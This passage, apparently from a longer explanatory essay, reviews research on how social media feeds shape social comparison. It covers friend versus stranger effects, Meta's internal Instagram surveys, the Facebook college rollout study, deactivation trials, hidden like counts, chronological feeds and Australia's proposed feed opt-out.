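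An experiment can remove the effect of such choices. In the last of five studies in *Negative Emotions Will Be Welcomed* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 173 people in China wrote down the name of a friend or a stranger. They then imagined that their grades were below average, and that this person either had won scholarships and ranked near the top or had grades like theirs. Afterwards they answered questions about how deprived they felt relative to others.

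| Person imagined | Relative deprivation, person doing much better | Relative deprivation, person doing about as well |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 4.69 | 3.95 |
| Stranger | 3.61 | 3.85 |

A successful friend made people feel more deprived, while a successful stranger made no significant difference. The similarity hypothesis predicts this contrast, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But a stranger in this experiment was only a name and an imaginary list of grades. The girl's strangers have faces, voices and kitchens, and she may watch them for longer than she talks to some of her friends. Liang and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a stranger's success bothered people more than a friend's. Those people were playing a gambling game, and they may have been pleased for a friend who won. The girl isn't playing such a game with the strangers in her feed, so the experiment with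 grades is probably the better guide, though it was very different from using a feed.

In a 2016 experiment by Brown and Tiggemann, young women looked at Instagram pictures of thin, attractive celebrities, of equally attractive unknown women, whom the researchers called peers, or of travel scenes. Seeing either group of women left participants less satisfied with their bodies than seeing travel scenes did, by similar amounts. Participants' reports of comparing themselves with the women in the pictures helped to explain the effect, as Pedalino and Camerini also note. The celebrity pictures reduced body satisfaction more in participants who were more devoted to celebrities, which supports the idea that people can treat somebody they have never met as a relevant standard.

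Because none of the participants knew the "peers", the experiment compares famous strangers with unknown ones and doesn't show how the effect of friends would have compared. It is evidence that strangers do affect people, and that a woman doesn't have to be famous to make others feel plain. Pedalino and Camerini describe a similar result from Lowe-Calverley and Grieve, in which idealized pictures of influencers made people less satisfied with their bodies whether or not the pictures showed large numbers of likes and followers. Signs of popularity may therefore add little once a beautiful person is on the screen, in which case popularity bias would matter mainly because it puts her there.

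Across larger collections of studies, seeing people who look better off tends to make viewers feel worse. Lin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 experiments in which seeing such people on social media had a small but reliable negative effect on body image and related self-judgements. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 83 studies that found a moderate link between comparing oneself online and worrying about one's body. The experiments give a better estimate of what exposure does, because the link could also arise if people who worry about their bodies compare themselves more. Neither meta-analysis shows whether friends or strangers have the larger effect.

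Teenagers in a small study by Meta thought that comparing themselves with friends hurt more than comparing themselves with strangers. *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes a focus group of 15 girls and young women with poor body image, followed by five-day diaries from ten participants and interviews with seven. The researchers concluded that celebrities appeared more often but that friends' posts were "more impactful", and that frequently seeing celebrities and influencers made their effect worse. However, Meta had picked participants who already felt bad about their bodies, and people are not always good judges of what influences them. They may remember a jealous thought about a friend more easily than a gradual change in how they expect a stomach to look.

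### When someone better off lifts the viewer

A similar person's success can also make viewers feel better. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologists Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had accounting students read about an outstanding final-year student. First-year students, who still had time to match her, then thought more highly of themselves. Final-year students, who saw in her success what they had failed to do, did not.

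Thomas Mussweiler, a German psychologist, has proposed that people first form a quick impression of whether they resemble the person they are comparing themselves with, then look for evidence that supports it. Evidence of similarity pulls their view of themselves toward that person, which is called assimilation, and evidence of difference pushes it away, which is called contrast. When he and his colleagues asked people about their athletic ability, comparison with a moderately good or bad athlete produced assimilation, while comparison with an extremely good or bad one produced contrast.

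Diel and colleagues (2021) collected reports of comparisons in daily life and found that people were inclined to try harder after comparing themselves with somebody moderately better off, and more inclined to give up when the gap was very large.

Similarity seems to increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm of comparison. In *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison*, Yu and Cingel (2025) asked 462 American students to recall the last time they had used social media. They reported how much they had compared themselves with superior people to see how they could be similar (assimilative comparison) or how they were different (contrastive comparison). The two were about equally common. Students who saw these people as similar to themselves reported more assimilative comparison (a correlation of 0.25), but not less contrastive comparison.

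Assimilative comparison was associated with more inspiration than shame and with higher life satisfaction, while contrastive comparison was associated with more shame than inspiration and with lower life satisfaction. The students reported their comparisons and their feelings in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have affected both answers. Even so, researchers who ask only about "upward comparison" may combine two kinds with opposite effects and conclude that comparison has little effect.

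Effects differ between traits, perhaps because people can attain some and not others. A sixteen-year-old who watches a young baker has years to learn to bake, so she is in the same position as the first-year accountants. But she can't learn to have longer legs or higher cheekbones. If a filter created the stranger's cheekbones, the girl may believe that an ordinary person looks like that and blame herself, so an influencer's ordinary surroundings could make the comparison more painful. In Meta's focus group, the teenagers who felt inspired had seen realistic posts that showed something within their reach.

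How a stranger appears may matter as much as who the stranger is. In March and April 2020, Meta surveyed about 100,000 Instagram users in nine countries and compared their answers with records of what they saw. It counted the 0.1% of accounts with the most followers as celebrities. People who saw more celebrities in the main feed reported more negative comparison and less positive comparison, according to Fairplay. People who saw more celebrities in Stories reported the opposite. Meta's researchers wondered whether this was because Stories look less polished. Stories also lacked like counts.

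If the "unpolished" explanation is right, the same star could have opposite effects on viewers in a studio portrait and in a casual video of her breakfast. One-sided familiarity could also protect viewers, because someone who has seen a star's everyday life may find it easier to identify with her. But the survey can't establish this, since Meta didn't assign people to watch celebrities in Stories or elsewhere. Those who open a star's Stories may be fans who already like to identify with her.

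According to Euronews, people who followed the Kardashians, Ariana Grande or Katy Perry reported more negative comparison, while followers of the actors Will Smith and Dwayne Johnson and the footballer Neymar reported less. One explanation is that the second group is known more for jokes, films and football than for glamorous pictures. Another is that more women follow the first group, and women reported more negative comparison in most of the countries anyway. Facebook said it hadn't asked anyone to name a celebrity. Its researchers had found these names among the accounts that people with high or low levels of comparison saw most often, as would be expected of accounts with over 30 million followers each.

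People report seeing Instagram posts that make them feel better about their looks almost as often as posts that make them feel worse. In February 2021, Meta surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries about body image. Fairplay reports that 26% often or always saw Instagram posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, and 23% often or always saw posts that made them feel better. Some people may belong to both groups. The two figures don't cancel out, because one bad moment may outlast several good ones, but an account of how strangers' posts affect people should include the benefits as well as the harm.

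### Age and sex

Burke and colleagues found that teenagers compared themselves with others on Facebook more than adults did, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference was much larger than any they found linked to what people saw there. Research they cite suggests one reason may be that older adults compare themselves more with their younger selves.

In Meta's 2021 Instagram survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys the same age. In the survey about looks, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's, compared with 33% of everyone asked.

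But Burke and colleagues found no overall difference between men and women. Their questions covered accomplishments and behaviour and didn't single out looks, so part of the gap on Instagram may be specific to appearance. In many of the non-Western countries in the Facebook study, particularly India, men reported more comparison than women. Indian men were also the exception in Meta's 2020 survey. Much of the earlier research that found women more prone to comparison was done in the West.

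None of these surveys shows whether teenagers or girls are more sensitive to comparisons with strangers in particular. Such comparisons might trouble a teenager more because she has fewer years of experience with ordinary bodies, or less because her classmates' opinions matter so much to her. Most of the studies that compared friends with strangers used young adult participants, often only women.

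### Many strangers or a few friends

Even if a friend's post hurts more than a stranger's, strangers could do more harm in total because there are so many of them. Suppose a user sees $n$ posts from a group, each has a chance $q$ of prompting a comparison, and each comparison lowers her opinion of herself by $h$ on average. With $F$ for friends and $S$ for strangers, the total is

$$H = n_F q_F h_F + n_S q_S h_S$$

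Strangers do more harm if they outnumber friends by more than a friend's post outweighs a stranger's, that is, if

$$\frac{n_S}{n_F} > \frac{q_F h_F}{q_S h_S}$$

If two of the girl's forty posts come from friends, about the share of friends' original posts in Instagram's main feed, the other 38 come from strangers. If half of those show somebody she could compare herself with, and the rest show dogs, recipes and text, that leaves 19 posts from strangers, 9.5 times as many as from friends. If a friend's post is three times as likely as a stranger's to prompt a comparison, and the comparison hurts twice as much, a friend's post does six times as much harm on average. Strangers' posts then do more harm overall, because there are 9.5 times as many of them. If the comparison with a friend hurts four times as much, a friend's post does twelve times as much harm, and friends' posts do more harm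 overall.

The 2021 survey allows a rough comparison of total harm, because its figures already reflect both how many posts people saw and how often those posts made them feel worse. Strangers accounted for more than four times as many cases as people known offline, so the cases involving people known offline would have to be more than four times as bad, on average, to do the same total harm. Stieger and colleagues found a factor of only about two. But each survey respondent described only one relationship, and people who remember being upset by a post may not remember a slight discomfort they felt many times.

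Pedalino and Camerini found a similar pattern. Each one-point increase in the gap between a participant and her close friends went with a body appreciation score 0.27 points lower, compared with 0.17 points for influencers, although that difference could easily be chance. The average gap was only 0.09 points for close friends but 0.62 for influencers. Multiplying each average gap by its associated drop in body appreciation gives about 0.02 points for friends and 0.11 for influencers. This calculation assumes that the gaps lower body appreciation, but a girl who already dislikes her body may rate herself below everybody. It still shows how influencers could matter more in total even if each point of difference from a friend hurts more.

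The sum is also valid only if the hurt from each comparison adds up. Midgley and colleagues' results suggest that it does within a session, but the standard people compare themselves with may behave more like an average. In the example where a friend's post counts for six, the girl's two friends count as 12 and the strangers as 19, so strangers have 61% of the weight in the feed's part of her standard. If she then watches forty more posts by strangers, half of which show people, their weight rises to 76%. The total hurt would grow by about two-thirds, but if all the strangers stand equally far above her friends, the standard would move only about a quarter further from her friends' level. If the standard does behave like an average, the first few beautiful strangers account for most of its rise, and watching them for an extra hour raises it only a little more.

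How long each hurt lasts could reverse the result. One in five people in Burke and colleagues' survey remembered a post from the past two weeks that had made them feel worse about their own lives. About a third of them said the feeling lasted less than half an hour, but 37% said it lasted a day or more. If 19 strangers each bother the girl for two minutes, that adds up to 38 minutes, far less than one classmate's post that spoils her whole Saturday. Seeing the classmate again on Monday could also prolong the feeling. The survey had no question about whether the longer episodes involved closer friends.

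Her feelings about the classmate may be mixed, and adding up only the hurt would miss this. Almost a third of those who remembered such a post felt very or extremely happy for the person who shared it, and slightly more than half did not wish they had missed it. How bad people felt was almost unrelated to how happy they were for the other person. Removing friends' posts could therefore spare some people a painful comparison but also deprive them of news they wanted.

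To settle the trade-off, researchers would have to record both comparisons and exposure. Recording comparisons is practical. In *Targets of comparison and body image in women's everyday lives*, Fardouly, Pinkus and Vartanian surveyed 146 women students at five random times a day for five days, asking whether they had just compared their looks with someone else's and, if so, whose. Tibber, Zhang and Wang sampled online and offline comparisons among 114 Chinese students five times a day for 21 days. If participants also donated their feed records, as TikTok users in the Australian research did, researchers could count how many friends and strangers each person had seen before each comparison, and estimate $q$ and $h$ for both groups.

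Those records might also show whether strangers' posts discourage friends from posting, as suggested earlier. In its 2021 survey, Meta asked people who had felt worse about themselves because of a post whether this had discouraged them from posting. Negative comparison ranked fourth among the bad experiences in the survey by how often people answered "yes" or "somewhat", and most of the posts that prompted it came from strangers. This gives the idea some support, although the answers are self-reports and don't show whether people posted less.

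## Does changing the feed change the comparisons?

A clean test of ranking would reorder some users' feeds, keep the number of posts the same, and check whether those users judged themselves differently than users whose feeds weren't reordered. Most experiments have changed something else too. The table lists the main kinds of experiment, roughly in order of how close they come to changing only the ranking.

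| Change | Whom users see | How much they see | Evidence on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reaches a college | The same fellow students, now online too | More | Indirect |
| People leave an app | People on other apps | Nothing on that app, more elsewhere | One unpublished pilot |
| A platform hides like counts | The same people, at least at first | Somewhat less | Indirect |
| A platform shows the newest posts first | A different mix of accounts | Less | None |

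If a change to the feed alters both whom users see and how much they see, and users feel better afterwards, the reason may be that they saw less impressive people or just that they saw fewer people.

### When Facebook came to college

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other American colleges in stages until September 2006, when anyone could join. Before then, nearly all users needed an email address from a college that Facebook had admitted. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this gradual spread as a natural experiment. They worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health.

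Braghieri and colleagues compared changes over time. Suppose students' distress rises by 0.10 points at colleges that have just got Facebook, and by 0.02 over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. A weak economy would affect both groups, so the difference of 0.08 is an estimate of Facebook's effect. The estimate is right only if distress would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. That isn't guaranteed, because Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health. But the researchers found no sign that distress was changing differently in the two groups before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time, and those with longer access had worse mental health.

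Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The 0.085 figure is an average for everyone at the college, including the 15% or so who had not joined Facebook.

The survey had no question about comparison, so the evidence that comparison caused the harm is indirect. Braghieri and colleagues reasoned that if comparison was the cause, the harm should be greatest among students who had reason to feel they were missing out or falling behind. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus and for those with credit card debt. These students could have suffered more for other reasons, such as loneliness, though the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how prone each student was to mental illness.

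After Facebook arrived, students came to think that their fellow students drank more, especially if they lived off campus and saw less of campus life for themselves. Students' reports of their own drinking changed much less. Their beliefs about others did not become more accurate, and by one of three measures they became less accurate. This may be because photographs of parties were common on Facebook, and presumably more common than photographs of people studying alone. The finding is some of the best evidence that a social network can change what people think is normal, which is close to changing the standard by which they judge themselves.

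The evidence for an effect on how students judged their looks is weaker. The estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero, and the estimate of extra harm to overweight students was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. But eating disorders are a crude measure, since many people feel unattractive without developing one.

The students were comparing themselves with one another. Facebook had no news feed at the time, let alone one that ranked posts or recommended strangers, so students visited each other's profiles to see what they had been doing. Facebook mainly showed them more of their existing reference group, and mostly that group's better evenings. If comparison explains the harm, a feed can be harmful without influencers, and replacing every stranger in the sixteen-year-old's feed with a classmate would not necessarily protect her.

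Braghieri and colleagues suspect that modern feeds do more damage than earlier ones, because ranking now brings users the most relevant posts, which they once had to look for. But they also mention that modern feeds might do less damage if showing a broader and more varied set of people dilutes comparison with peers. Because their data end in 2008, they can't tell which is right.

### Leaving the app

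Quitting Facebook removes all of its posts from a person's view, however they were ranked, so a study of people who quit can't isolate the effect of ranking. Meta ran such a study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. It became public in November 2025, when lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms described it in a brief. According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), the brief cites internal documents in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project without publishing the results. One of its researchers allegedly wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

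Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was a pilot with a flawed method. According to LegalReader, he said it had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Researchers call this an expectation effect. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may say that they do. Fast Company reports that Stone said Meta was disappointed by the study's failure to overcome this problem, not by its results.

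The objection is fair, but the finding still has some value. Expectations could explain all or only some of the improvement, and a week-long pilot can't show which. The lawyers chose which documents to quote, and news reports of their brief give the direction of the effects but not their size.

Even if people really did compare themselves less, the result is hard to interpret. Someone who leaves Facebook for a week has fewer people to compare herself with, so she would probably report less comparison even if she still judged herself by the same standard. To find out whether her standard had changed, researchers would have to ask her how good-looking or successful she thought a typical person was.

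The largest published trial dealt with participants' expectations better but included no questions about comparison. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered about a quarter of participants $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about leaving social media, but they also knew how long they had been asked to stay off.

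Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, but that result no longer met the trial's threshold for significance after a correction for the many outcomes tested.

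Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram had a larger effect, 0.111 standard deviations. This fits the worry about young women and appearance, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory. The benefit of leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35, which a theory based mainly on young people's looks would not predict.

Data from participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps, including four minutes on Instagram. Both groups spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The trial therefore mostly compared seeing people on one app with seeing people on several others, rather than with not seeing people online at all.

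This makes the result for young women more puzzling. If they felt better because they made fewer painful comparisons, the people they saw on other apps must have bothered them less than the people on Instagram. TikTok showed them plenty of strangers, so strangers alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps Instagram's pictures were more polished, or perhaps the women were relieved to see less of their friends. The improvement may also have had nothing to do with comparison.

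The trial has other limits. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it, and those who would give up an app for $25 a week may care less about it than others. Participants also left the app individually while their friends stayed. If a whole school left Instagram together, a girl there would not miss plans her friends made on it, and they might find another way to share their photographs with her. Facebook's arrival at a college affected everyone there at once, which is one reason its effect may differ from that of one person leaving.

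### Hiding the likes

Meta's Project Daisy hid the number of likes on other people's posts without changing whose posts appeared in the feed. Users could still see the likes on their own posts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard based on leaked Meta documents, reports that Meta's aims included reducing negative comparison, making people less nervous about posting, and showing that it cared about users' wellbeing. Meta tested the change widely on Instagram, but on Facebook only in Australia.

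Users who tried the design cared less about likes, and some reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". On Facebook, teenagers also worried less about being judged, but older users worried as much as before about getting likes. These results don't measure comparison, and testers who liked the idea may have been inclined to say it helped.

We can also learn little from the test about comparisons of looks or wealth, because hiding like counts mainly prevents comparisons of popularity. The girl can no longer see that her classmate's picture got 200 likes when hers got twelve, but she can still see the classmate's face. In earlier experiments, seeing images of attractive people lowered viewers' satisfaction with their own bodies however many likes the images had, which suggests that hiding the counts would do little to change how the girl judges her body.

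Hiding likes doesn't necessarily change the ranking, because the software can still count them, but it might do so indirectly. One tester told Meta that a hundred thousand likes might make them stop to read a meme they would otherwise scroll past. When viewers use popularity to decide what to look at, popular posts get more attention, which leads the ranking system to show them to more people. Hiding the counts should weaken this part of popularity bias, but the published results don't show whether it did.

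Daisy cost Instagram about 1% of its revenue, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Meta's researchers recommended launching it on Instagram in March 2020 but admitted that their findings didn't strongly support doing so and called it a judgment call. It launched in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. This probably reduced its effect, because a teenager who is troubled by likes may never look for the setting.

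In August 2026, after a major trial in the United States, Meta agreed to make further changes for teenagers. These include time limits, a "school mode", and disabling likes and filters, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026). Filters alter the faces that teenagers see and time limits alter how many they see, so if teenagers start to compare themselves less, it will be hard to say which change was responsible. Meta could find out by introducing the changes one at a time in different places.

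### Newest first

For three months in 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users, chosen at random, with chronological feeds that showed the newest posts first. The experiment was part of the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics that produced the deactivation trial, and its results appeared in *Science* in 2023.

Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, and more of what they saw there was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from politically moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

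This is strong evidence for the first link in the chain, that ranking changes who appears in a feed, but not for the other links. Guess and colleagues sorted sources by their politics and reliability, not by how attractive or rich the people in the posts were, and they didn't study whom users compared themselves with. Their finding that users' opinions of political parties didn't change doesn't show whether users felt less attractive or poorer.

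The experiment also took place in 2020, before Reels had filled feeds with recommended strangers, so it mostly reordered posts from friends and followed accounts. Switching a user to a chronological feed of followed accounts today would also remove many strangers, so it could change whom she sees much more.

The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous. His criticism matters here mainly because a project like this leaves some questions unstudied. For example, researchers with free access to the same feeds could have rated the people in them.

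### Australia's proposal

In September 2026 the Australian government proposed requiring platforms to offer users a clear choice between a personalized feed and one with posts from accounts they follow. The plan is called "My Feed, My Way", according to HuffPost Greece's *Instagram*. It is part of a draft law, the Digital Duty of Care, that would require platforms to reduce harm to users and allow fines of up to 100 million dollars. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* that users could make the chronological feed their default.

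The default feed matters because few people switch to the alternative they already have. Mosseri guessed that a low single-digit percentage of Australians use Instagram's Following view, according to Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”* (2026). He attributed this to people not knowing about the view, and admitted that Instagram could make it easier to find. In Australia, but not in the Netherlands, the app also returns to the ranked feed whenever a user reopens it.

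On 10 September, while the government was consulting on the plan, Mosseri told reporters that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when Instagram removes the ranking. He also said that users become much less satisfied with the app and with individual posts. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replied that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on the app. This addresses engagement but not satisfaction. People in the deactivation trial wanted payment to leave an app and then felt slightly better without it, so users might similarly dislike the new feed and still be better off with it. That possibility needs evidence, and dissatisfaction could also mean that the feed had become worse.

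Mosseri gave no exact figures, "as much as" describes the largest fall rather than the usual one, and his company earns money from engagement. Still, the 2020 experiment found a change in the same direction. He also repeated his argument that brands would fill a chronological feed, adding that creators would get less space and that "your friends get drowned out even more" (quoted in Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*).

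If he is right, the exposure average could rise while the number of impressive people a user sees falls. Suppose the girl now sees forty posts a day, ten of which show fashion models. In a chronological feed she loses interest sooner and sees only twenty posts, but eight of those posts show models because she follows several clothing brands. The share of posts showing models rises from 25% to 40%, while their number falls from ten to eight. She is slightly better off if each comparison hurts separately, but she may be worse off if her standard follows the average of what she sees. Another girl, who follows only her classmates, would see no models in her chronological feed.

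A law that gives people a chronological feed also gives them more control over who appears, so its effect on comparison depends on whom they follow. A friends-only feed would remove the brands as well, but the college study suggests that friends' posts can also do harm.

By late October, Mosseri and the American commentator Michael Shellenberger had separately objected to parts of the proposal, according to *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026). If the law passes, it could help researchers even if few people choose the new feed. For example, Australia could ask platforms to show the prompt to randomly chosen users some months before everyone else, and survey both groups about comparison in the meantime.

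### Changing who appears but not how much

An experiment can isolate the effect of whom people see only if it holds the amount they see roughly constant. Facebook's test of showing users 20% more or less content from friends came close, since time on the app hardly changed, but withholding Reels from some Instagram users changed both whom they saw and how much they saw. Neither test is known to have measured how users compared themselves with others.

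Outsiders can now run such experiments without a platform's help. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and the extension moved those posts down for some users and up for others. The reordering changed how warmly users felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and it also affected how angry and sad they reported feeling.

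The experiment was about politics, but it shows that reordering a feed can change people's feelings within days while they keep using the same app. A similar experiment on social comparison could use a model to rate how polished or expensive the scenes in each post look, then move some of the most lavish posts down and more ordinary ones up. Participants would report whom they had compared themselves with and estimate what a typical person their age looks like, earns or owns. If only the first answer changed, the reordering would have affected whom participants compared themselves with but not their idea of what is typical.

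Extensions like this work in a web browser, but the girl watches videos in a phone app. Reordering her feed would probably need the platform's cooperation, or a law that required it. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, Mosseri conceded at the September briefing that ranking gives too much weight to what Instagram can measure easily and too little to what it can't. Comparison is hard to measure, but Meta has been asking users about it since at least 2018 and could ask the same questions of people whose feeds it has reordered.
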